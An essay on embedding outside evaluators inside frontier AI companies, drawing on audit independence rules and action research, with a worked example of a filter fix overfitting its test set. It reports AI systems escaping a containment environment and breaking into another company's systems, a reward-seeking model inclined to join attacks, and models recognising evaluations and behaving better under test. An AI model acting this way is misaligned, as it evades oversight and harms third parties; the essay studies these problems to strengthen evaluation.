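# Keeping embedded AI evaluators independent of the companies that host them

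## What embedded evaluators do, and what independence and validity require

An embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who assesses an AI developer from within, with access close to an employee's. Before 2026, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, let outsiders test their products but kept them away from the offices where those products were developed. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let small teams from outside research organisations work on their premises. The developer, called the host, lends the evaluators desks and computers, decides how much they may see, and usually reads their reports before the public does.

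The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessors add independent methods and a fresh perspective to the deep knowledge a company's own teams have of their systems. Embedding is meant to combine these strengths in one person. But an embedded evaluator gains an insider's knowledge through time, access, colleagues and a badge, all of which the host can give and take away.

### Testing from outside

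Most outside testing is still done remotely. The developer of a finished or nearly finished model gives the evaluator access to its API, the interface for sending text to the model and receiving its replies. The evaluator writes tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer network, sends them to the model and scores the answers. Sometimes the developer supplies a variant without the usual refusals, so that the evaluator can also measure abilities the refusals would hide. OpenAI also asks outsiders to review its own testing methods, and asks subject experts to try the model on real problems from their fields. OpenAI says it does all this to guard against "self-confirmation".

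An evaluator with only API access can test a model but sees very little of how its developer uses it. This matters because developers use their newest models internally, often before anyone outside the company can. The models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing code, running experiments and helping to train the next model. The danger depends on what the agents can access, who monitors them and how the company responds to warnings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators cannot assess these factors by querying a finished model and have to observe the company at work.

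An embedded evaluator can use the company's systems, staff and documents. The evaluator can run tests on the live systems instead of on a copy. Staff can explain how people really use a procedure and where they think it is weak, which the written version may leave out. Documents include incident reports, logs and the results of the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as an employee who does the same kind of risk assessment, or as a senior researcher in alignment (the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds a less technical benefit: evaluators on site can follow the decisions that govern how the company builds and deploys a model, and can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

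### Why anyone wants evaluators so close

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, claim five benefits for embedding, starting with security. An evaluator with deep remote access has to send credentials over the internet, and a thief who obtained them might copy the model or plant a back door in it. A company that hosts evaluators on its premises can issue them its own laptops, escort them and keep the most sensitive material in one room. European Central Bank teams already inspect banks in much this way, working from lockable offices with read-only access to the bank's systems.

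Embedded evaluators can also examine risks that arise from the company's infrastructure and habits. A developer could in principle build a replica of its internal environment for outsiders to test. But the outsiders would struggle to verify that the replica matched the original, which keeps changing as the company retrains models and gives them new tools and permissions.

Embedded evaluators can also investigate more deeply, because they can follow up on something unexplained the same day. When two outside groups investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they asked how the company had compiled the data they were reading, found limits in it, and requested a fuller set of records. Someone on site can also compare what managers report with what staff do, and may notice omissions.

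The remaining two benefits concern accidents. Evaluators may find a weakness before it causes harm. If harm does occur, an investigation can start sooner because the contracts are already in place and the investigators know the systems.

The evidence for all this is still thin. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, they had only two short visits to draw on, a pilot and an inquiry into a single incident. Both support the claim that evaluators with access find things a remote tester would miss, but they are much weaker evidence that a standing arrangement would continue to do so. The last two benefits also go largely to the host. OpenAI said that its July incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an evaluator who prevents the next one does the company a considerable favour. This is good for everybody, but it also makes the evaluator partly a helper to the company.

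### How 2026 unfolded

- March: one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.
- July and August: during internal testing, OpenAI models escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. A planned two days on site became six.
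- September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed with a promise of "employee-like access", which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, dates to 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.
- 18 September: more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls on every frontier company to embed evaluators who keep full editorial control, meaning the right to decide what their reports conclude and how they say it. On the same day Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.
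- 22 September: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to work by. One of these would give the company time to fix findings before publication.
- 15 October: Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the start of employee-like access for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team numbered six and worked with company equipment on company premises. Anthropic also reported that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.
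- 16 November: OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned a stay of six weeks from early December.

The November pilots are narrower than the September promises. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access on offer "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen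 the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge, and he seems right on both counts. "Embedded" therefore covers a range of access, from a desk and a short list of approved documents to something close to what an employee has. Governments have also started to take an interest. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluation of the general-purpose models that its AI Office classes as carrying systemic risk.

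### Independence, in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent if they can choose methods, reach conclusions and report them without pressure from the host or dependence on it. Auditors have long had to consider what this requires, because companies choose and pay the people who check their accounts. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants maintains an international ethics code that requires auditors to have two kinds of independence. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that the auditor reaches a conclusion without being affected by anything that would compromise their judgement. Independence in appearance means that the auditor avoids any circumstance significant enough to make a reasonable and informed outsider think their judgement had been compromised.

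Independence in fact and independence in appearance do not always go together. A scrupulous evaluator whose spouse owns shares in the host may be independent in fact but will never appear so. Another may own no shares and have contracts that raise no concerns, but be less independent in fact because they have grown fond of the host team they work near.

The appearance of independence matters more than usual in embedded evaluation because outsiders cannot repeat the work. When readers also cannot examine the evidence, they have to judge the conclusions by how much they trust the evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative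 for those conclusions.

Under Anthropic's test, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The Forum's signatories say that the host should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no reward may depend on the findings. These criteria mostly test the appearance of independence, but they can be checked. Operational independence is harder to achieve than it sounds when the evaluator works in the host's office, on the host's laptop, with the host's models.

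### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it. Social scientists divide it into several kinds, three of which matter for AI evaluation.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Charnock and colleagues cite a model that Anthropic calls "Hacker-Opus", which seeks high scores in training for their own sake. Anthropic's automated alignment tests measured something narrower than alignment, because they did not detect severe misalignment in this model, which showed a strong tendency to join in when researchers simulated an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

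An evaluation has external validity if its result holds in ordinary operation. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well in the test and differently in real use. During one stretch of training of OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%, according to work that Charnock and colleagues cite. More time and better access might help evaluators work out how such a model behaves in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, argues that outside evaluators currently have too little of either.

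An evaluation has internal validity if the evaluator has correctly identified a cause. Suppose a company's research speeds up in the year its staff begin to rely on AI agents. The agents may be the reason, or the company may have hired more people and bought more chips. METR faced a question of this kind at Anthropic. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also unsure about them.

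Independence guarantees none of the three. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for studying how dangerous a malicious user could make one of its openly released models. One of the tests, ProtocolQA, asks models to troubleshoot biology procedures. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. An evaluator with no ties to OpenAI would have obtained the same inflated scores from the earlier version and published them in good faith.

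A dependent evaluator can still be right, so dependence is a reason to check its conclusions against evidence rather than dismiss them. Anthropic was grading itself when its August 2026 Risk Report judged the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the models Anthropic had in mid-July, after METR read a private version of the report and a good deal of other non-public data. Unlike Anthropic, METR thinks the models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Their agreement on the level of risk doesn't prove them right, particularly since METR got its data from Anthropic, but a reader who rejected the company's conclusion because of its source would have rejected one that a critic with better access later endorsed.

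### Five threats, and where each gets in

The accountants' code sorts threats to an auditor's judgement into five types: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A threat is a circumstance that could bias the auditor's judgement, whether or not it has done so. Accountants who identify a threat must assess how serious it is and, if it exceeds an acceptable level, remove the circumstance, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat to that level, or decline the work. AI evaluators are not bound by this code, and their nearest equivalent is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The five types still apply well to embedded evaluation, because each can arise there in a recognisable form.

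Self-interest is the danger that a financial or other stake will sway the evaluator. The most obvious stake is payment, which evaluators have partly removed. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. METR is funded by donations and has accepted free access and usage credits from several developers. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that other stakes remain, because AEF-1 misses pending job offers and recent employment, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and doesn't address the evaluator's interest in future access. The last objection is the hardest to dismiss. Transluce and OpenAI already intend a fuller assessment for early 2027, with details still to settle, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping to be invited back, an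 incentive that no rule about fees removes.

Self-review arises when people assess work that they helped to design or improve. Advising a company can lead evaluators into it. METR gave OpenAI 17 recommendations on how to run a study of its open model before reviewing that study. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR then judged whether the finished study had dealt with the six items it considered most urgent. Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI is even more advisory, because its findings are mainly for the company's own researchers, who are to use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz remarks that the assignment looks a lot like contract work. Action researchers, who work with an organisation to change it while they study the change, accept this double role from the outset.

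Advocacy is the promotion of a client's position to the point where objectivity suffers. In an embedded engagement, it arises through public statements, such as a joint launch, a quotation in the host's safety report, or an appearance before legislators. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers may improve their reputation by submitting to credible scrutiny. That benefit depends on the evaluator's credibility. A milder form of advocacy can arise without any loyalty to the host. Organisations that spent years asking for access have a stake in showing that access works, and may be slow to call a disappointing pilot a failure.

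Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the evaluator too sympathetic to the host, or too ready to accept its work. This threat grows with the length of the stay, which puts independence in conflict with validity. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because a company's systems change so quickly that findings from an occasional visit soon go out of date. They are probably right, but continuous presence also turns a host's staff into colleagues. The extreme case is co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs its critics and so makes them harmless. Some evaluators already have friends at the company when they arrive, and Bak-Coleman complains of a "revolving door" between AI companies and the groups that assess them.

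Intimidation covers pressure, actual or perceived under the code, that deters an evaluator from acting objectively. This pressure can come from any power the host keeps for itself. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and decides on every request for further access. Anthropic had a more direct power over an October review, for which METR's staff read only the company's internal report, because it could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review of their work. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it doesn't show what they would have written without the veto, and they may not know themselves.

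An embedded evaluator sees only what the host agrees to show. The accountants' list does not include this danger because financial auditors, who commonly have a legal right to see a company's books, seldom face it in so stark a form. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Even an evaluator with no stake in the host, no past advice to defend, no friends there and nothing to fear could study an unrepresentative sample of records and, in good faith, reach the wrong answer.

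## How advising the host can distort the assessment

An evaluator who finds a hole in a safety system usually has some idea of how to close it. Withholding that idea would make little sense, since everyone involved wants a safer system and the host's engineers will probably ask. But once the host adopts the idea, the evaluator's next test is partly a test of the evaluator's own work. This is the most ordinary form of the self-review threat, and it can distort the assessment even when everyone is honest, because people look less hard for faults in their own suggestions and tend to check a fix with the same cases that prompted it.

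Action researchers know this problem well because they deliberately take on both jobs, changing an organisation and studying the change. *An Introduction to Action Research* describes the method as "research in action, rather than research about action". According to *Overview of Action Research Methodology*, the researcher who starts such a project doesn't try to stay objective and instead openly acknowledges their bias to the other participants. That isn't enough for a safety evaluator, because readers outside the company want to know whether a system is safe, and they can't learn that from an admission of bias. But action researchers have spent half a century working out how the double role affects evidence, and much of what they learned applies to an evaluator who takes on that role unintentionally.

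### The cycle, step by step

Susman and Evered (1978), in *An Assessment of the Scientific Merits of Action Research*, defended the method as a remedy for what they saw as conventional science's failure to produce knowledge that solves practical problems. They divided a project into five phases, which the researcher and client repeat as needed. Suppose an embedded evaluator is working on a content filter, a program that blocks dangerous requests before they reach a model.

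1. Diagnose: researcher and client define the problem. The evaluator finds that the filter misses harmful requests when the user spreads them over several messages.
2. Plan: they compare possible remedies. The evaluator suggests that the filter should read the whole conversation.
3. Act: they choose a remedy and carry it out. The host's engineers retrain the filter, probably using the requests it missed as examples.
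4. Evaluate: they study the consequences. The evaluator runs the same requests again, and the filter now catches most of them.
5. Learn: they work out what the project has taught them that holds beyond this one case. The evaluator reports that the company had a weakness and has repaired it.

An action researcher would find nothing improper in this, because the client wanted a better filter and got one. The fourth step is a problem for a safety evaluator, because the public will take its result as an outsider's independent judgment of the filter, when the evaluator supplied both the fix and the test.

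Current engagements could easily lead to this distortion. Under the principles that Constantin reported, OpenAI gets time before publication to fix the problems an evaluator finds. Someone then has to confirm the fixes, and the obvious candidate is the evaluator who found the problems. METR has already advised on the design of an OpenAI study and then reviewed it. More recently, it stress-tested the company's monitors, and Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI announcement that the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of them. If OpenAI has changed the monitors on METR's advice by then, METR will be assessing changes it recommended.

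Developers also go through this cycle of finding and fixing failures without any outsider. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used what it learned to build new tests, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring, and then restored limited access. This was sensible, but because the new tests and the improvements came from the same failures, a good score on the tests is better evidence that the old failures are gone than that new ones won't appear.

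### What critics found wrong with the double role

Robert Rapoport's *Three Dilemmas in Action Research* (1970) is an early, sympathetic critique of the method that draws on projects at the Tavistock Institute in London. Rapoport named dilemmas of ethics, goals and initiative.

Action researchers face an ethical dilemma because they have duties to the client, the client's employees and other scientists, and these duties conflict over matters such as confidentiality. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator in that position may learn at one company how to fix a problem at the other, but have promised not to mention it. If the evaluator then recommends something similar, it is hard to tell where the idea came from. An evaluator who gives no advice still knows one company's secrets while working at the other, but has fewer occasions to use them.

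Rapoport's dilemma of goals is the conflict between the client's wish to have a problem solved and the researcher's wish to understand it. Under time pressure, the client's wish tends to take priority. In the filter example, the engineers might ship three changes at once and see the score rise. They would not need to know which of the three raised it. The evaluator would, because the public wants to know whether the protection will still work on the next model, and nobody can predict that without knowing what produced it.

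The dilemma of initiative concerns who chooses the question. A client who brings a researcher a problem also brings a theory of what is wrong, and the researcher may never look beyond it. *Controlling action research projects* says that researchers should consciously choose how a project starts, how authority is distributed within it and how formal its terms are. The OpenAI pilots divide the initiative between the company and the evaluator. METR's first assessment, for example, covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stretch of training in which a model learns from rewards). Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it goes. This keeps OpenAI from dictating METR's questions, though METR has less say over which run it examines.

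In *The three threats of action research* (2004), Ned Kock, an information systems researcher, sorted such worries into three threats that a researcher could act on: uncontrollability, contingency and subjectivity. Uncontrollability means that the researcher can influence the organisation but doesn't run it, so the client may reorganise, lose interest or change something else halfway through. Contingency means that the findings depend so heavily on one setting that it is hard to separate causes or to say what would happen elsewhere. Subjectivity means that deep involvement with a client may affect how the researcher interprets the evidence.

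Kock proposed three remedies, roughly one for each threat. To address contingency, the researcher picks a unit of analysis that occurs many times within the project, such as a meeting or a work group, and compares the instances. To address subjectivity, the researcher borrows from grounded theory, a method of sorting raw material into categories by explicit coding, so that others can inspect how the data led to the conclusion. To address uncontrollability, the researcher goes through the cycle several times, so that a single accident or reorganisation can't decide the result.

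AI evaluators are better placed than Kock was to use the first two. Transluce will be able to read a large number of transcripts from OpenAI's past training and evaluation runs and compare them with one another. Two people can code the transcripts separately, without knowing which date from before a fix and which from after. This takes little effort and makes them much less able to see improvement just because they hope for it. Some contingency remains, because all the transcripts come from one company.

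Repeating the action research cycle is harder, because Apollo Research has four months and Transluce six weeks, and the host may retrain its models within that time. Each extra round also gives the evaluator another suggestion to defend. Repetition was meant to make action research more rigorous, and it probably does for a researcher who answers to a client and a journal. But an evaluator who advises in every round becomes less detached from what they are assessing, even as they collect more data.

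Action researchers have also had to explain how their work differs from consultancy. Kock, Avison and Malaurent (2017), in *Positivist Information Systems Action Research*, note that action researchers often draw on their professional expertise to provide a valuable service to a client while advancing their academic field. A consultant can offer the same service without the second aim. Richard Baskerville and Trevor Wood-Harper took this up in *A Critical Perspective on Action Research as a Method for Information Systems Research* (1996), where they distinguished the two occupations on five grounds:

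- Motivation: the researcher hopes for knowledge, and the consultant for commercial reward.
- Commitment: the researcher has obligations to the research community as well as to the client.
- Approach: the researcher collaborates with the client, who buys the consultant's outside view.
- Basis of recommendations: the researcher argues from a theory, and the consultant from what has worked for other clients.
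- Understanding of the organisation: the researcher gains it by making changes and watching the results, and the consultant by independent analysis.

The comparison is less favorable to researchers than it looks, since the consultant is more detached than the researcher on the third and fifth grounds. It is useful for noticing when a research project is turning into consultancy. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should, when the client keeps asking for help and the researcher keeps putting off the part that only other researchers want.

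Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI is close to this border. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and it will use its own platform for what OpenAI describes as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Its main commitment is to OpenAI, though it will also publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses. The work may well do more for safety than a detached assessment would, but it would be a mistake to count it as one. OpenAI makes that mistake easy by calling all four organisations "assessors".

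### Agreements and frameworks declared in advance

Robert Davison, Maris Martinsons and Ned Kock published the best-known set of safeguards in *Principles of Canonical Action Research* (2004). They call for an agreement between researcher and client, a cyclical process, a guiding theory, change through action, and learning through reflection. Each principle comes with questions that a reader can ask about a finished study. On the agreement, the reader asks whether both sides thought action research suited the situation, and whether they specified the focus, the client's commitment, the roles, the objectives and how to measure them, and the methods of collecting and analysing data. On the cycle, the reader asks whether the researcher diagnosed the problem independently, and whether the project ended for a reason the researcher can state.

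Transluce's published terms with OpenAI do well on roles and commitment. They cover access, costs, staffing and how disagreements are escalated, up to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They are also clear about the focus of the work. Transluce will judge how well a set of OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. But the announcement sets no standard for how well the tests must do this, and no limits on the advice Transluce may give. Transluce is to give "independent insights to the company and to the public", and an insight for the company can easily be a suggestion for a better test. If OpenAI takes such a suggestion, Transluce could end up grading a test it helped to write in the larger assessment that both hope to carry out in early 2027. A sentence in the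 agreement could specify who would review the test in that case.

An agreement governs conduct, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the researcher decided what to look for before or after seeing the data. In *Action Research: Its Nature and Validity* (1998), Peter Checkland and Sue Holwell accepted that nobody can repeat an action-research project the way a chemist repeats an experiment, because the organisation will have changed. They asked for a weaker standard, recoverability. The researcher must declare the framework of ideas and the method for applying them beforehand, so that an interested outsider can later reconstruct the process and criticise it. In *Themes, Iteration, and Recoverability in Action Research*, Holwell places this standard between the repeatability of natural science and the mere plausibility of a good story, and adds that action researchers have almost totally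 neglected the principle of declaring everything in advance.

Holwell's own example is a study in which seven researchers from different disciplines examined contracting in Britain's National Health Service at 30 sites over four years. The team began with a model of how contracting was supposed to work, used it to structure the first interviews, and replaced it with richer models as the evidence came in. Because each version survives, a reader can follow how the team's thinking changed. Holwell judges that the study meets the criterion, but Holwell helped to devise that criterion, so the judgment is to a small extent self-review. The example still shows that the framework may change during the project, provided that readers can see the change.

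We can apply this to Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from 30 September, proposed that assessments should try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. On 1 October, its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) named four claims that a developer must be able to make about scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend. The pilot, announced on 16 November, also has four claims, but two of them are weaker. The October version required strong tests and red teaming (deliberate attacks by people looking for faults) to suggest that the model "does not have a propensity for subversion", whereas the November version, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, requires only that they fail to elicit subversion. A model that hides its propensity well would meet only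 the November version. The October version also required that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but the November version requires only that it "would be detectable", which a company could satisfy with a monitor that nobody reads.

This may be no more than editing, and the narrower claims are certainly easier to test in four months. But nobody outside could have noticed the change if Apollo had not declared its framework first. Declaring it cost Apollo a blog post. (Formal registration of a study is a stronger version of the same idea.)

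Others have made similar demands of AI evaluators without reference to action research. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the testers have thought of all the serious threats, that the tasks are a fair proxy for the real danger, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, and want regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 25 earlier works on AI evaluation, offers a template and checklist for reporting an evaluation's background, design choices and the reasons for them. Evaluators can add this information to the reports developers already publish with a model. OpenAI also says the most useful evaluation reports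 specify the claim the setup was meant to test.

Secrecy limits all of this, but most of an evaluation's method can be public even when the answers can't. Readers need the data to repeat an experiment, but they can recover the process from an account of what the evaluators asked, in what order, how they scored the answers and what they changed along the way. An evaluator negotiating with a host would therefore do well to give up detail about results before detail about method, though readers with only the method still have to trust that the evaluators followed it. Transluce can publish no results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, so only those who receive the full report can recover that part of its findings.

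Rapid change harms recoverability more than secrecy does. Holwell's team could treat the health service as roughly the same institution from one year to the next, but an evaluator's diagnosis of a filter in early December may describe software that no longer exists in January. The record therefore has to identify the version tested at each step and list every suggestion the evaluator made, with the date and the host's response. Without that list, nobody can tell later which parts of the system the evaluator is in a position to judge.

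### How close should an evaluator get?

In the 1990s, programme evaluators, who judge things like school reforms and health campaigns, argued heatedly about how close they should be to the people whose work they evaluate. David Fetterman started the argument with his 1993 presidential address to the American Evaluation Association, on what he called empowerment evaluation. In this approach, the people who run a programme evaluate it themselves. They agree on its mission, rate how well they are doing, and plan improvements, while the evaluator coaches them.

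Daniel Stufflebeam replied in 1994 that helping people to help themselves is worthwhile, but that the purpose of an evaluation is to determine a programme's merit. If the staff control the evaluation and the evaluator only assists, the programme can give its funders a favourable account of itself with a professional evaluator's name attached. Michael Scriven made a related argument in 1997. He had long distinguished formative evaluation, which helps improve a programme during its development, from summative evaluation, which judges it for someone deciding whether to buy, fund or close it. Coaching might serve the formative purpose, but Scriven did not think self-evaluation could replace an external judgement.

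Fetterman's best answer was that evaluators also make mistakes because they are outsiders. He argued that staff know where a programme is weak but have little reason to tell a stranger who will leave in a fortnight and may cost them their funding. Staff are also more likely to act on a criticism they have made themselves. He added that an external evaluation could still run alongside the staff's own. Stufflebeam and Scriven could accept almost all of this and still object that staff who know a programme's faults may be unwilling to tell outsiders about them.

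Later evidence didn't settle the matter, but it cast doubt on the larger promises. Robin Lin Miller and Rebecca Campbell (2006) examined 47 published cases of empowerment evaluation and found that practitioners varied widely in how closely they followed its principles. Practitioners also gave little emphasis to whether the people a programme was meant to help gained power.

In developmental evaluation, which Michael Quinn Patton named in 1994, the evaluator joins the team designing a programme and feeds back evidence as the design changes. Patton argues that some programmes never stop changing, so an evaluator who insists on fixed goals and a fixed version will either freeze the programme for the sake of the study or judge a version the staff abandoned months ago. Critics usually reply that someone on the design team shares responsibility for the design and is the wrong person to judge it.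 Patton can answer that he never offered developmental evaluation as a way to reach a final verdict, and that somebody else can provide one once the programme has settled.

Although frontier AI seems an ideal case for Patton because it never settles down, most of Patton's reason for putting the assessor on the design team disappears when the assessor is judging a model. Unlike a school reform, a model can be saved as an exact copy, called a checkpoint, and OpenAI has agreed to share checkpoints, among other things, with Apollo and METR. An assessor with checkpoints from before and after a change can put the same questions to both, as often as necessary, while the engineers carry on working. Checkpoints help much less with assessing the company, because nobody can save a copy of a response team or of the habits of the people who read its alerts. Staff who know that someone is studying them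 may also behave differently.

Recent AI evaluations show the benefits of working closely with the organisations that use the systems. In *It Doesn't Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues evaluated an AI assistant deployed in a manufacturing setting by drawing on its users' expertise. They report that this gave a more nuanced and accurate picture of how the assistant performed in practice. A standard benchmark would be unlikely to detect the complaint in their title. The results also informed improvements to the assistant. This is a good use of an evaluation, but rerunning the same questions afterwards would exaggerate how much the assistant had improved.

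*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-stage cycle that starts with the concerns of people outside the AI industry. In its running example, teachers worry that they and their students will defer to a chatbot. The evaluators turn this worry into something observable, plan a test, run it, analyse the results, explain them to the school and then monitor what happens. Each stage produces a document, from a "context brief" to a monitoring report, so an outsider could recover the process much as Checkland and Holwell wanted. The first stage also addresses Rapoport's problem of initiative, because the school, not the vendor, chooses the question. However, CIRCLE is a proposal, and in its last stage the evaluators check whether the controls introduced after the evaluation are working. If they recommended those controls themselves, they would be reviewing their own advice.

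Fetterman and Patton were largely right that closeness produces better knowledge, but that doesn't settle who should deliver the verdict. Embedded evaluation exists largely to inform people outside the company, and for that purpose Stufflebeam and Scriven have the stronger argument. An evaluator can get as close as Patton recommends while gathering evidence, as long as someone who didn't shape the system judges it.

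### A fix that fits the test

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator writes 40 harmful requests, tests a content filter on them, and gives the engineers the list along with some advice. The engineers use those cases to build a fix. The evaluator reruns the original 40 requests, then writes 40 new ones of the same kinds that the engineers have never seen.

| Filter | Requests | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
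| Before the fix | Original 40 | 24 | 60% |
| After the fix | Original 40 | 38 | 95% |
| After the fix | Fresh 40 | 29 | 72.5% |

The apparent gain is 95 − 60 = 35 percentage points, but only 72.5 − 60 = 12.5 points carry over to fresh requests. The other 22.5 points, nearly two-thirds of the apparent gain, reflect how closely the fix fits the requests on the list. The old filter missed 16 of the original requests, and the new one misses only 2. If the old filter would also have missed 16 of the fresh requests, the fix has repaired 5 of those 16.

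The fresh requests might happen to be harder or easier than the originals. The evaluator can check this by running the old filter on them too, which is simple if the host has kept a copy. The difference could also be due to chance. With 40 requests in each set, the standard error of the 12.5-point difference is about 10.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +33 points, and the fix may have done nothing. If both rates stayed at their current values, the evaluator would need about 110 requests in each set before the interval excluded zero.

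So an evaluator should hold back many tests and must use them sparingly. Suppose the engineers try 20 worthless variants of the old filter, each with a 60% chance of catching any given request, and ask for every variant's score on the same 40 held-back requests. The best of the 20 would catch about 30 requests by luck alone, which is more than the real fix catches. Once the host has used scores on a held-back set to choose between versions, the evaluator can no longer treat that set as held back.

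Keeping tests secret is harder for an embedded evaluator than for a remote one. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, such as held-out tests. An evaluator who runs a test on the host's devices, as Transluce's staff will, should assume that the host could read it afterwards. The practical answer is to keep the test requests off the host's machines until the engineers have frozen the fix, then run them once and write new ones for the next round.

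Even a secret test fails if the model recognises it as a test. When Apollo Research assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But it also remarked far more often that it might be under evaluation, so Apollo had less confidence in the improvement.

### Separating advisers from assessors

Held-back tests stop engineers from fitting a fix to the answers, but they don't cover problems the evaluator failed to think of. If the evaluator never considered that people might write harmful requests in Welsh, there will be no Welsh in the original requests, the advice or the fresh requests, and the filter will pass without being tested on it. The evaluator's judgement also affects the scoring. Suppose that three of the fresh requests in the invented example are borderline, and that an evaluator who is proud of the fix counts them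 as caught. The score rises from 29 to 32, and the gain from 12.5 points to 20. The remedy for both problems is to have someone else write and score the final test.

US law applies a version of this rule to auditors. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars the auditor of a US public company from keeping that company's books or designing its financial information systems, among other services. Research on whether such services had corrupted audits gave mixed results. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more of them from their auditors showed more signs of managing their earnings. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no link between these services and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.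 The case for separation in auditing therefore rests partly on appearances. The case is somewhat stronger in AI evaluation, because an adviser's test cases can leak into the fix even when the adviser's judgement is sound.

Separating evaluation from advice completely would waste expertise, because few people can do this work and the one who found a flaw usually understands it best. It would also be wrong for an evaluator to withhold a remedy for a serious danger just to stay independent. Three less strict arrangements would preserve most of the benefit of separation. The evaluator can record a verdict on the existing system before offering any advice. The evaluator can describe the failure and leave the host to design the remedy. If the host does adopt a remedy the evaluator proposed, a colleague who had no part in it, or preferably another organisation, can test the result. OpenAI already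 has four outside groups on its premises. When its researchers change something on Goodfire's advice, it could ask one of the other groups to check the change.

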